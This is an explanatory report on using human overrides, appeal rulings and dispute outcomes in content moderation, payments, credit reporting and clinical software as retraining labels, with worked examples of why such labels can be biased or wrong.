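# Using overrides and appeal outcomes as retraining labels for deployed models

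## How overrides and appeals become training labels

Organisations use machine-learning models to make or recommend decisions about people, such as which posts to take down, which card payments to block, which insurance claims to deny, and which drug to offer a patient. People later reverse some of these decisions, as when a doctor chooses a different treatment or a moderator restores a post after its author appeals. Each reversal creates a record of the case with an answer that differs from the model's, and some operators train the model's next version on these records.

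A model of this kind learns from examples rather than hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as the text of a post, with a label, which is the answer the model learns to reproduce, such as "breaks the rules" or "fraud". Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A deployed model is one whose outputs already feed real decisions, and retraining means training again on fresh labels and replacing the old version with the result. The label is the only information about the correct answer used in training, so training pushes the model towards a wrong label just as hard as towards a correct one.

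An override is a professional user's decision to replace or ignore the model's output. An appeal is a request for review by the person a decision affects, or by someone acting for them. A dispute is a formal contest between two parties, such as a cardholder and a merchant, and its outcome is the ruling or settlement that ends it. A correction label is a training label taken from any of these. A case is contested if somebody overrode, appealed or disputed it, and uncontested otherwise.

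### Why operators want correction labels

Some models get their labels from routine records. The American College of Surgeons built its surgical risk calculator on 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals, which had recorded who died or had complications, so every prediction could be checked against an outcome. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a model that reads photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. No hospital database held the correct answers, so experts had to supply them. The developers trained the model on 128,175 graded images and checked it against the majority decision of at least seven board-certified ophthalmologists. That was expensive, and written output is even harder to check. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million medical encounters a week, which is more than clinicians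 can read.

Even when the true answer to a case eventually becomes known, it may arrive long after the model's decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this wait the "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers notice charges they did not make. In insurance claims it can last months to years, and in clinical prediction about as long. An operator can monitor the model's inputs in the meantime, but this is a poor substitute for true answers. In Solozobov's experiments on about 590,000 card transactions, this monitoring caught every simulated change in what the transactions looked like, but it missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

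Some labels never arrive because the decision itself prevents them. The standard label in payments is the chargeback, a bank's reversal of a card payment that the cardholder has disputed. A blocked payment cannot produce one, so nobody learns whether the blocked customer was honest. Researchers call such data selectively labelled, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known answer. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company Ant International got around this when comparing fraud models. From June 8 to August 2, 2026, the models scored payments to small merchants without intervening in any of them, and the team waited to see which payments went bad. This meant letting through any fraud the models would otherwise have stopped. Confirmed cases are also scarce. The training data for the company's wallet business contained only 732, compared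 with a pool of 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories.

By comparison, correction labels look easy to obtain. They come from work people already do, often soon after the decision, and they concern the deployed model's own output on real cases. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, estimate that 50 clinicians managing chronic disease would generate 500,000 to 750,000 records of responses to AI recommendations in six months, with no separate labelling effort. This estimate is rough and counts acceptances as well as overrides. On online platforms, Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users in the European Union contested 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own appeal systems over two years, and that the platforms overturned about 30 percent of them, which amounts to nearly 50 million potential labels.

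### From output to release

A model goes from one version to the next in six steps: model output, human response, logged outcome, conversion to a label, retraining, and release. Content moderation is a good example because the large platforms have published a fair amount about their moderation processes.

The model usually makes a prediction, which a later step turns into a decision. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system then chooses whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers. TikTok's systems similarly remove content automatically when confidence is high and otherwise pass suspected violations to moderators, according to its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general. Users appeal against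 the action rather than the prediction, so a reversal may mean that the model misjudged the post, or only that the operator had set the threshold for automatic removal too low.

The next step is the human response, if there is one. Meta's *Appealed content* (2022) describes this step for Facebook and Instagram. A person whose post is removed receives a notice and can accept the decision or ask for another review. If the new reviewer agrees with the removal, the post stays down. If the reviewer disagrees, the post goes to yet another reviewer, whose decision is final. Restoring a post therefore takes two reviews in its favour, while upholding the removal can take just one, so the two outcomes are not equally reliable, even though they look it in a database.

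The operator then logs the outcome, and the log's contents limit what anyone can learn from it. A reversal reveals the reviewer's answer when the only choices are "remove" and "keep", but when a doctor rejects one drug out of dozens, the rejection alone does not show what the doctor would have preferred. Singh and colleagues therefore want the log to include the patient's condition, the recommendation, the clinician's identity and response, the action the clinician took instead, the payment contract in force and, once known, what happened to the patient.

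An operator has to write a rule for converting overrides and appeal outcomes into labels. The simplest rule turns "removed, then restored on appeal" into "does not break the rules". Roblox (2025), the gaming platform, describes roughly this approach: when moderators overturn a decision on appeal, the example joins the company's training dataset. Roblox (2024) described a looser process, in which appeal moderators could flag the types of case on which the system needed more training. TikTok is vaguer, saying that human moderation in general provides "feedback" to its models. An operator can also fail to convert appeal outcomes into labels at all, as when Meta's systems kept removing a cartoon of Colombian police long after users had begun winning appeals over it.

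For retraining, operators typically mix correction labels with other material. Roblox adds examples that its policy experts pick by hand, user reports and artificial examples written by language models. It sends the same examples to several people and looks for at least 80 percent agreement. It also splits the labelled data into training and evaluation sets. The split helps operators detect a model that has merely memorised its training data, but it is less useful for detecting a slant in the labels, since a slant present in both sets will not show up as an error.

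The last step is release. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, deploys the system only once it consistently beats existing methods, and monitors it continuously after that. People then contest some of the released model's decisions, which starts the next round of labels.

Clinics can use the same steps. In an example from Singh and colleagues, software recommends that a patient with heart failure start an SGLT2 inhibitor, which lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure. An experienced internist sees a potassium level of 5.6 and rejects the recommendation. The system logs the rejection and what the doctor did instead, and treats the pair as a preference for the doctor's action over the drug in similar patients. After retraining, the software should rank the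 drug lower for patients with high potassium.

Chargebacks correct approvals, whereas moderation appeals mostly correct refusals. Suppose a fraud model approves a card purchase, and six weeks later the cardholder tells the bank that somebody else made it. The bank reverses the payment, and the operator labels the transaction as fraud. Han and colleagues define their labels this way, as recorded fraud or chargeback. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* likewise explains that the company's fraud model takes in feedback from merchants whenever they mark payments as fraudulent. A platform that learns from its authors' appeals therefore gets little information about harmful posts it left up, and a payments company that learns from chargebacks gets no information about honest customers it turned away.

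### The four premises

The argument for all this is attractive. The labels are cheap and plentiful, they track current conditions, and they point at the deployed model's own mistakes. Singh and colleagues go as far as to call the override "the most valuable data point the system produces" in fields where the users are experts and the consequences are visible. They base this on work in one live deployment and have yet to publish tests of their framework's predictions. But the argument needs more than good data volumes. It needs four things to be true:

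1. The overturned decision was wrong.
2. The reviewer was right.
3. The operator can drop the uncontested cases, or count them as correct.
4. All of this still holds after retraining.

People reverse decisions for reasons other than error, so a reversal doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), notes that platforms often judge an appeal under the rules in force at the time of the appeal, even if the rules have changed since the original decision. A post can therefore be restored even though the model applied the old rules correctly, and a label marking the original decision as wrong would be false.

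Reviewer error is a different problem. Here the reviewer means to say that the model got the case wrong, but the reviewer's own answer is incorrect. TSPA points out that appeals commonly go through the same tools and structures as the original reviews, which keeps the two consistent but also makes a mistake in the process more likely to survive the appeal. Earlier research on systems that hand difficult cases to people typically assumed an "oracle", a source of correct answers during training. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, dropped that assumption. In their "closed" pipeline, the same fallible people who decide the hard cases also provide the training labels, which is much closer to how an operator learns from appeals. If those people share a blind spot, nothing inside the pipeline will reveal it.

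How much an operator can infer from an uncontested decision depends on the contest rate, the probability that somebody contests a decision of that kind. The lack of an appeal would prove a decision correct only if people contested every wrong one, but appellants select themselves. TSPA describes them as people who mostly believe they did nothing wrong and care enough to go to the trouble. A one-click form draws many more appellants than a long one, and people who doubt that anyone will listen often do not bother. Meta warns readers not to treat the number of appeals as a measure of its accuracy, since people appeal for many different reasons. The same caution ought to apply when operators use appeals to train a model.

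Finally, retraining affects the next set of labels. A new version denies different requests, so different people appeal, and the operator trains on the resulting labels. Because of this feedback loop, assumptions that held for one version may not hold for the next.

### A running example

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these premises, a model denies 1,000 requests from group A and 1,000 from group B. The requests could be insurance claims or account reinstatements. In each group, 300 of the denials are wrongful and 700 are rightful, so the model's denials are equally accurate for both.

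The groups differ only in how often they appeal. People in group A appeal 40 percent of their wrongful denials and people in group B appeal 5 percent, perhaps because fewer of them know that they can. Nobody appeals a rightful denial. Reviewers overturn 95 percent of the wrongful denials they see. The expected number of correction labels is then

denials × share wrongful × contest rate × share overturned,

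which gives 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 114 for group A and 1,000 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 14.25, or about 14, for group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 300 |
| Appeals | 120 | 15 |
| Correction labels | 114 | about 14 |
| Wrongful denials left uncorrected | 186 | about 286 |

The true error rate is 30 percent for both groups, but using correction labels to count errors would put it at 11.4 percent for group A and 1.4 percent for group B. The eightfold gap between these estimates equals the gap in the groups' contest rates.

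The example also favors the practice by assuming that nobody appeals a rightful denial. Reviewers therefore can't overturn one by mistake, and all of the roughly 128 correction labels are accurate. An operator could check every label and find nothing wrong. The problem is the roughly 472 wrongful denials that produced no label, most of them in group B. To find those, the operator would need a random audit, a careful review of cases drawn by chance whether or not anyone had contested them. An audit of 100 denials from each group should find about 30 wrongful ones in each.

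## What an override, an appeal ruling and a dispute outcome record

In the running example, every denial that reviewers overturned was wrongful. Operators usually can't assume this. If a log records only the original decision and its replacement, the two can differ for at least six reasons, and only one of those is a mistake the model could have avoided.

| Why the decision changed | Label the case should yield |
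|---|---|
| The model erred on information it had | The reviewer's answer |
| The reviewer had information the model never received | None, until the operator adds that information to the model's inputs |
| The rule changed | The new answer, for a model that will apply the new rule |
| One side did not respond | None |
| The operator made a goodwill concession | None |
| The user could not or would not carry out a sound recommendation | None against the recommendation, though the case may show that the user needs support |

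When rules change, an appeal outcome can be a good training label but a bad measure of model error. Suppose a platform bans a slogan in March, its model removes a post containing the slogan in April, and the platform lifts the ban in May and restores the post on appeal in June. The removal was correct under the April rules, so the reversal doesn't show a model error. But "allowed" is the correct label for a model that will apply the June rules. The operator should train on that label after relabelling older posts with the same slogan, so that the training data doesn't contain near-identical posts with opposite labels.

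When a company gives a regular customer a $20 goodwill refund to avoid an argument, it has decided that keeping the customer is worth $20. The refund gives the model no information about whether the charge was correct.

An operator using the table has to know which row a case belongs in. That depends on who made the ruling, what evidence they had, what happens when someone doesn't respond, and what the log records.

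### Overrides

The software's user decides whether to override it. A doctor, for example, has the patient's chart, can ask questions, and often has the patient in the room. There is no opposing party, so nobody wins by default, but the software may force the doctor to respond before doing anything else.

In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an alert of this kind in 15 primary care clinics. The alert used fixed rules rather than a trained model, but its log resembles the one a model's operator would have. When a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, the alert interrupted and proposed starting or increasing a drug. The doctor had to accept the proposal, postpone the alert to the next visit, or override it and give a reason.

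The alert fired 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those cases, or 88 percent, doctors said they planned to repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. None of these reasons implies that the drug was wrong. Doctors gave the reason "will order different dose" for only 11 overrides, which at least suggests a different answer.

The doctors' typed comments are more informative, and they cover several rows of the table. "Angioedema to ACE!" describes a dangerous reaction to the recommended class of drug. That override records an error if the reaction was in the data the software used, and missing information if it wasn't. "Pt refuses" describes the patient's choice. "Not PCP" means that the alert reached the wrong doctor, and "done" suggests that the doctor agreed with the alert. All four would look the same in a log that kept only "overridden".

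Even a doctor who clearly overrides an alert may follow its advice later. Doctors who received the alerts placed orders in line with the advice for 49.9 percent of patients, compared with 34.6 percent for doctors who did not receive them. Samal and colleagues infer that the alert may have prompted some doctors to order the treatment later, outside the alert window. The log would then show a rejection of advice that the doctor went on to follow, which is another reason to record what the doctor did next.

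Users sometimes override an alert because it fires at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert about unverified home medications that fires when physicians start their review before pharmacists have finished theirs. Overriding the alert at that point is sensible, but a model trained on those overrides would learn that home medications should not be checked.

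### Five categories and a capability score

Singh and colleagues argue for training on overrides in an April 2026 paper, but they also hold that many overrides should not count against the recommendation. They sort overrides into five categories, exclude one from training, and use the other four to update different parts of the system. The central part is the reward model, which scores how good an action is for a patient in a given condition under a given payment contract.

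| Category | What lies behind the override | What to update |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something that is missing from the chart, such as skipped doses | The system's description of the patient |
| Judgment | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The reward model |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing |
| Protocol | A clinic rule takes precedence | The system's description of the clinic and its contract |
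| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | The capability model |

By this scheme, most of the 650 overrides in the kidney study would probably count as workflow and yield no label. The 11 dose changes would be more useful. Singh and colleagues consider a modified recommendation the most informative response, because it records the clinician's preferred action and shows that the original advice was close.

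The capability category is the new idea. Suppose the software recommends starting a heart failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor. The primary care clinician, a nurse practitioner two years out of training, knows that guidelines support the drug but has never started anyone on it, and refers the patient to a cardiologist instead. If 35 of 50 clinicians do the same, a system that treats every override as evidence against its recommendation learns that referral is better and stops recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues call this systematic loss of correct but difficult recommendations "suppression bias". They expect it to do the most harm where advice would help most, because clinicians need little support to follow easy recommendations.

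Their remedy is to estimate each clinician's capability, κ, as a number between 0 and 1 for each area of medicine. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative action a′ to the recommendation r is then

P(a′ preferred to r) = σ(β(κ) × [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ.

R is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When β is larger, the clinician's choices follow the true merits more closely, and training gives those choices more weight. The system first holds the reward model fixed and scores each clinician by how well the model predicts their choices. It then holds the clinicians' scores fixed, updates the reward model, and repeats both steps.

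Singh and colleagues describe the framework as robust to suppression bias by construction, but their equations don't guarantee this. In the example, 35 less capable clinicians refer and 15 more capable ones prescribe. β enters the training objective twice, as a weight and inside the probability, so the drug gets the higher learned reward only if 15 × β² for the capable group exceeds 35 × β² for the others. The capable group's β must therefore be more than about 1.53 times the other group's. With β₀ = 2, β₁ = 1 and capabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the ratio is 2.9 to 2.2, or 1.32, so the system still suppresses the drug.

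The capability score is also circular. If the reward model starts out favouring referral, it will be bad at predicting the choices of clinicians who correctly prescribe instead, and those clinicians will get low scores. Singh and colleagues recognise this danger and propose starting from credentials and experience, checking the trained reward model against patient outcomes, and starting again if the actions it prefers are associated with worse outcomes. That check is hard to do well because the patients whom clinicians refer may already have been sicker.

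The framework still has no experimental support, and the paper's override rates for internists and nurse practitioners are only illustrative. Clinicians do not label their overrides by category, so the system would have to guess each category using the same reward and capability models that the guesses help to train. Singh and colleagues have not shown that this three-part loop converges.

The scheme has no category for clinician error, so it would count an experienced clinician's confident mistake as judgment and use it to train the reward model. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases.

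### Evidence the model never received

A reviewer's ruling can be correct and still make a bad label if it relies on evidence outside the model's inputs. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the examples of a physician who considers wishes a patient has only spoken aloud, and of child welfare workers who hear a caller's report when the algorithm receives none of the conversation. Reviewers may also seek new evidence. In the survey behind *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, cardiologists most often said they would order further investigations if the AI contradicted them. Their final diagnosis could then depend on a test result that did not exist when the model ran.

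Insurance appeals won on new documents have the same structure. A hypothetical policy covers a knee scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy. The insurer's model receives 100 claims with identical features, x, and no physiotherapy records, and denies them all. Forty of the patients did the physiotherapy, and their clinics have the notes (the extra evidence, w). A reviewer who sees both x and w pays those 40 claims and upholds the other 60 denials, and all 100 of the reviewer's rulings are correct.

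Now write r for the ruling, with 1 for "pay" and 0 for "deny", and suppose the operator trains on rulings for all 100 claims. The model can't tell the claims apart, so it must give all of them the same probability p of being payable. Under the usual training loss, the average penalty is

−[0.4 × ln p + 0.6 × ln(1 − p)],

which is smallest at p = 0.4. In general, the best a model can do is learn q(x) = P(r = 1 | x), the share of cases with those features that reviewers would pay. For any model f, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

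E[(r − f(x))²] = E[(q(x) − f(x))²] + E[q(x)(1 − q(x))].

Training can shrink the first part to zero. The second part, 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in this example, comes from differences in w, and neither more data nor a larger model will reduce it. If the model must answer yes or no, it will be wrong 40 times if it denies everyone and 60 times if it pays everyone. Keswani and colleagues build this limit into their set-up. Their experts see x and w but the classifier sees only x, so no model trained on x can reproduce the experts' predictions.

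Training on appeals alone makes the model less accurate. If only the 40 patients with notes appeal, all 40 labels are "pay" and the model learns p = 1 for these features. The next version then pays all 100 claims, including 60 it should have denied, so the number of errors rises from 40 to 60 even though all 40 rulings were correct.

The original denials were wrong given all the facts, but reasonable given what was in the file. A better response is to ask claimants for physiotherapy notes before deciding, or to add the clinics' records to the model's inputs. Once the model receives this information, the same rulings become good labels.

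*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* offers a partial test for finding these cases in the data. If x predicts the experts' decisions almost perfectly for some group of cases, then those decisions do not depend on unseen information. The 100 knee claims would correctly fail the test, because x predicts payment with a probability of only 0.4. But the 40 appealed claims would pass it, because the reviewers paid every one. The test therefore needs rulings on cases that nobody appealed.

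*Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studies whether college advisers who work with an algorithm use private knowledge to decide which students to help. It proves that records of the algorithm's inputs, the advisers' actions and the students' later outcomes cannot settle this, because the records could be identical whether or not the advisers use such knowledge. The study instead uses the advisers' written logs of their meetings with students. Override and appeal records have the same limit, so an operator needs reviewers to note, when they rule, what evidence changed their minds.

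Reviewers' accuracy can't replace such notes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that an expert can do worse than an algorithm overall and still have information that no algorithm trained on x could capture. An operator who discards overrides from clinicians with poor accuracy may lose some of that information.

Even when a clinician writes down the reason for an override, the correct label can be unclear. *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* describes asthma software that advised a clinician to increase a patient's medication after a breath test. The patient reported well-controlled symptoms, so the clinician decided that the test must be wrong and overrode the advice. The patient's report was extra evidence, but the clinician may have been wrong about the test.

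### Appeal rulings

A platform's staff normally hear the first appeal. Users in the European Union can then go to an independent dispute settlement body under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. It asks the platform for the disputed content and judges whether the decision followed the platform's policies, interpreted with regard to human rights. If the platform does not send the content within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user by default. The platform must engage in good faith but can reject the ruling.

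Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers decisions from April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after viewing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after viewing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default, content not supplied | 7,378 |

When the centre saw the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 percent of the time. Including default decisions raises the figure to 88 percent, and about four in five of the rulings for users involved no judgment of the content. Defaults rose from 52 percent of 1,565 decisions in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers November 2024 to August 2025, to 72 percent in the newer figures. Such a rise can increase the overall overturn rate even if the quality of moderation stays the same.

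The two kinds of ruling can differ widely for account suspensions. In the earlier report, which included defaults, the centre overturned more than 90 percent of suspensions. In the newer one, it had received the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, out of more than 5,000 eligible disputes, and it overturned 35 percent of the suspensions for which it had content. A model trained on every "overturned" suspension would learn that nearly all suspensions are mistakes, although the centre agreed with most of those it could examine. The 35 percent is not a reliable error rate, since the cases for which platforms supplied content may differ from the rest.

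The centre's chief executive, Thomas Hughes, gave two main reasons for defaults in an interview with Jahangir (2025), *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. Some platforms cannot find the content from the details the user provided, and some refuse to share it, for instance because they think the dispute falls outside the centre's remit. Neither reason indicates whether the post broke the rules. The user always wins a default, whether the original decision was right or wrong, so the win itself is not evidence either way.

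Suppose the running example changes so that 80 people in group A with rightful denials appeal alongside the 120 with wrongful ones, and the operator fails to send the file in half the cases of each kind. The 100 people affected win by default, 60 of them wrongfully denied and 40 rightfully denied. Reviewers examine the other 100 cases, overturn 57 of the 60 wrongful denials and uphold all 40 rightful ones. The log then contains 157 reversals, of which 40, about a quarter, are false labels. All 40 come from defaults rather than reviewer errors. Dropping the defaults would leave 57 reversals, all of them accurate labels.

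Reviewed rulings also need some interpretation. "Overturned" means the content is allowed if the platform had removed it, and forbidden if the platform had left it up. The centre overturned 52 percent of platforms' decisions to remove content and 63 percent of their decisions to leave it up. Some rulings allow content only under certain conditions. The centre told Meta to restore a Czech photographer's nude picture but show it only to adults, and it told Facebook to restore an image of testicular self-examination behind a warning screen. An operator that labels every restored post "does not break the rules" loses those conditions.

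The centre and the platform may also apply different standards. A French user asked for the removal of a Facebook post that told non-binary people to see a psychiatrist. Meta had already reviewed the post and decided it broke no rules. The centre overturned that decision, citing the stated rationale of Meta's hateful conduct policy and the company's general principles. The two disagreed about how to read the policy, so Meta would have to decide which reading its model should learn before using the ruling as a label.

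Platforms often do not follow the centre's rulings. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 68 percent of those decisions and knew of only a handful of cases where the platform had complied. An operator that takes its labels from a post's final status would therefore record most of these reversals as losses for the user.

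### Chargebacks and credit disputes

The outcome of a card dispute determines who pays. According to Visa (2019), the cardholder's bank passes the dispute to the merchant's card processor, and the merchant either accepts the loss or sends documents in its defence. A merchant that misses the deadline loses automatically, according to *Understanding Visa Chargeback Time Limits*, a guide from ClearSale, which sells fraud protection. A merchant may sensibly decide that a $15 sale isn't worth the paperwork.

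The log keeps a reason code, which can make the outcome look more certain than it is. According to Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes*, the code for counterfeit-card fraud is based on the cardholder's denial of making or authorising the payment and the bank's finding that somebody used a card reported as counterfeit. The payments company SeamlessChex says that in fraud disputes Visa assigns liability automatically when the bank files, and the merchant's side has to challenge it afterwards. The log can record a dispute as fraud whether the customer's card was stolen or the customer forgot about the purchase.

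Whether this makes the label unsuitable depends on what the model is for. A merchant that wants to predict which payments will cost it money can train on every chargeback, including those it lost because it did not contest them. If it wants to identify thieves, it should leave out the uncontested chargebacks or find other evidence of fraud. Otherwise the model may learn to block honest customers who dispute purchases they have forgotten.

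Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy*, a credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate an item that a consumer disputes. It must delete or modify the item if it proves inaccurate or incomplete, or by default if nobody can verify it. A genuine debt is therefore deleted if the lender has lost the paperwork. This rule fairly protects consumers from a lender's bad record-keeping, but it makes "deleted" a poor label for "false". The bureau can also restore the item later if the lender certifies that it is accurate, which would reverse the label without any change in the facts.

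The dispute log adds little information. Lenders answer disputes through a shared electronic system by marking the item as verified, changed or deleted, according to the law firm Cento Law. Some do this without investigating. In *Supervisory Highlights* (2024), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator, reported that its examiners found debt collectors that deleted disputed items instead of investigating them. Other companies answered few or no disputes for months, or gave every dispute the same answer.

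Deletion can be the wrong remedy even when the consumer is right. CDIA, an industry association, quotes an earlier CFPB finding that credit bureaus had deleted thousands of disputed accounts when, in many cases, they should have replaced negative information with accurate positive information. A model trained on those outcomes would learn to remove accounts that should have been kept and shown in good standing.

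Dispute outcomes can also depend on how willing the operator is to give way. ProPublica (2026) analysed credit report complaints that consumers had submitted through the CFPB rather than directly to a credit bureau. Experian resolved nearly 20 percent of them in the consumer's favour in 2024 and less than 1 percent in 2025. TransUnion's rate had roughly halved by October 2025, while Equifax, which had just agreed to a legally binding reform of its dispute process, showed no similar decline. The drops coincided with the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB. The credit bureaus say that many complaints are illegitimate, and that credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute negative entries, file many of them.

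Either explanation is a problem for using these outcomes as labels. Experian's credit files are unlikely to have become twenty times more accurate in a year, yet its 2025 outcomes would give a model almost no examples of errors. One Texan complained that a fraudulent account remained on their credit report despite earlier disputes. Equifax granted relief but TransUnion and Experian did not, so the same complaint would produce a correction label at one company and none at the other two.

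## When the reviewer is wrong

After an operator removes every default, goodwill refund and rule change from its log, the remaining cases are those where a reviewer looked at the same facts as the model and reached a different answer. Reviewers make mistakes, even when they are doctors or judges, and if the model is good, most of these disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes.

### What a disagreement implies

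Take a model that is right 95 percent of the time and a reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time. There are two possible answers, the reviewer judges every case, and the two make their errors independently. Out of 1,000 cases, the expected counts are:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 |

The reviewer makes 100 errors and the model makes 50. They disagree in 140 cases, of which the reviewer is wrong in 95 and the model in the other 45 (32 percent). An operator that turns all 140 overrides into labels therefore gets 95 false ones, about two thirds of the total.

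More generally, if the model's accuracy is a and the reviewer's is b, then

P(model wrong | they disagree) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)].

This exceeds one half when b(1 − a) > a(1 − b), which simplifies to b > a. The reviewer therefore has to be more accurate than the model for most overrides to be correct. If they are equally accurate, an override is correct exactly half the time. The table gives the share of overrides that are correct.

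| | Reviewer 80% accurate | Reviewer 90% | Reviewer 95% | Reviewer 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 80% accurate | 50% | 69% | 83% | 96% |
| Model 90% | 31% | 50% | 68% | 92% |
| Model 95% | 17% | 32% | 50% | 84% |
| Model 99% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 50% |

The same reviewer's overrides become worse labels as the model improves. A reviewer with 90 percent accuracy can usefully correct a model with 80 percent accuracy, but if the model reached 99 percent, over 90 percent of that reviewer's overrides would be wrong. Override labels that helped an operator two versions ago may therefore no longer help.

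Most overrides are still wrong even if the model's and reviewer's errors are not independent. If the model stays 95 percent accurate and the reviewer 90 percent, and both are wrong in a share c of cases, the share of overrides that are right is (0.05 − c) / (0.15 − 2c). Independence corresponds to c = 0.005. If both are wrong in 3 percent of cases, the share falls to 22 percent, and if they are never wrong together, it rises only to a third.

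### Overriding only when confident

Reviewers usually see the model's output, though, and override it only when they are confident, perhaps because they have information the model lacks. Suppose the reviewer acts on 80 percent of the 45 correct disagreements and 20 percent of the 95 mistaken ones. That gives 36 correct overrides and 19 false ones, so 65 percent of the labels are right. For half the labels to be right, the reviewer would have to act on correct disagreements at about 2.1 times (95/45) the rate of mistaken ones.

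An operator can test whether most of its reviewers' overrides are right by checking whether the reviewer and model together are more accurate than the model alone. With two possible answers, these conditions are equivalent, because each correct override turns a wrong decision into a right one and each false override does the reverse. In the example, accuracy rises from 95 percent for the model alone to 96.7 percent with the reviewer.

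The middle-ear study mentioned earlier allows a check of both the calculation and the reply. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 images, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's answer in view. The AI was right on 95 percent of the images and the clinicians, at first, on about 64 percent. With those accuracies, the formula predicts that clinicians would be right in about 9 percent of disagreements. According to the figures in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, they were right in at most 46 of 499, which is also 9 percent. (There were three possible diagnoses, so the formula is only approximate here.)

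After seeing the AI's answer, the clinicians adopted it in 395 of the 499 cases. They were right in about a third of the other 104, which are the rejections mentioned earlier. Being selective made their overrides more than three times as accurate, but most were still wrong. Junior residents were right in 17 percent of their rejections, senior residents in 47 percent and professors in 42 percent, so even the professors' overrides would have made poor labels.

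The clinicians in this test had a single still image and no patient to examine, so they had little chance to use the private knowledge on which the reply depends. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured the value of that knowledge directly. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI never received. They compared the readings with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

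The history brought the radiologists' assessments 4 percent closer to the benchmark, but the AI's predictions produced no average improvement, even though the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the radiologist's reading and the AI's would have outperformed the AI alone, so the radiologists did know something useful. But they gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

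The predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain and hurt those who were confident. A confident radiologist's reading may therefore be a better label if the operator records it before showing the prediction.

### How often real overrides are right

Pretrial release decisions are a good test because the law gives judges the single goal of limiting missed court dates and new arrests. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large US city where judges see an algorithm's risk scores and its recommendation to release or detain. A judge might override the recommendation simply because they prefer to detain more people. To remove this effect, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compare each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate.

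The comparison is limited by selective labels, since nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so judges see similar defendants, and some judges release many more than others. The economists used the misconduct rates among the defendants these judges released to estimate what would have happened if everyone below a given risk score had been released.

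On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides no better than random choices. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

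An operator would struggle to identify the good judges from its log. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges, did so for similar-looking defendants, and had about as many years of experience. Singh and colleagues propose basing clinicians' starting capability scores on credentials and experience, but if clinicians resemble these judges, those scores would be little help in deciding whose overrides to trust.

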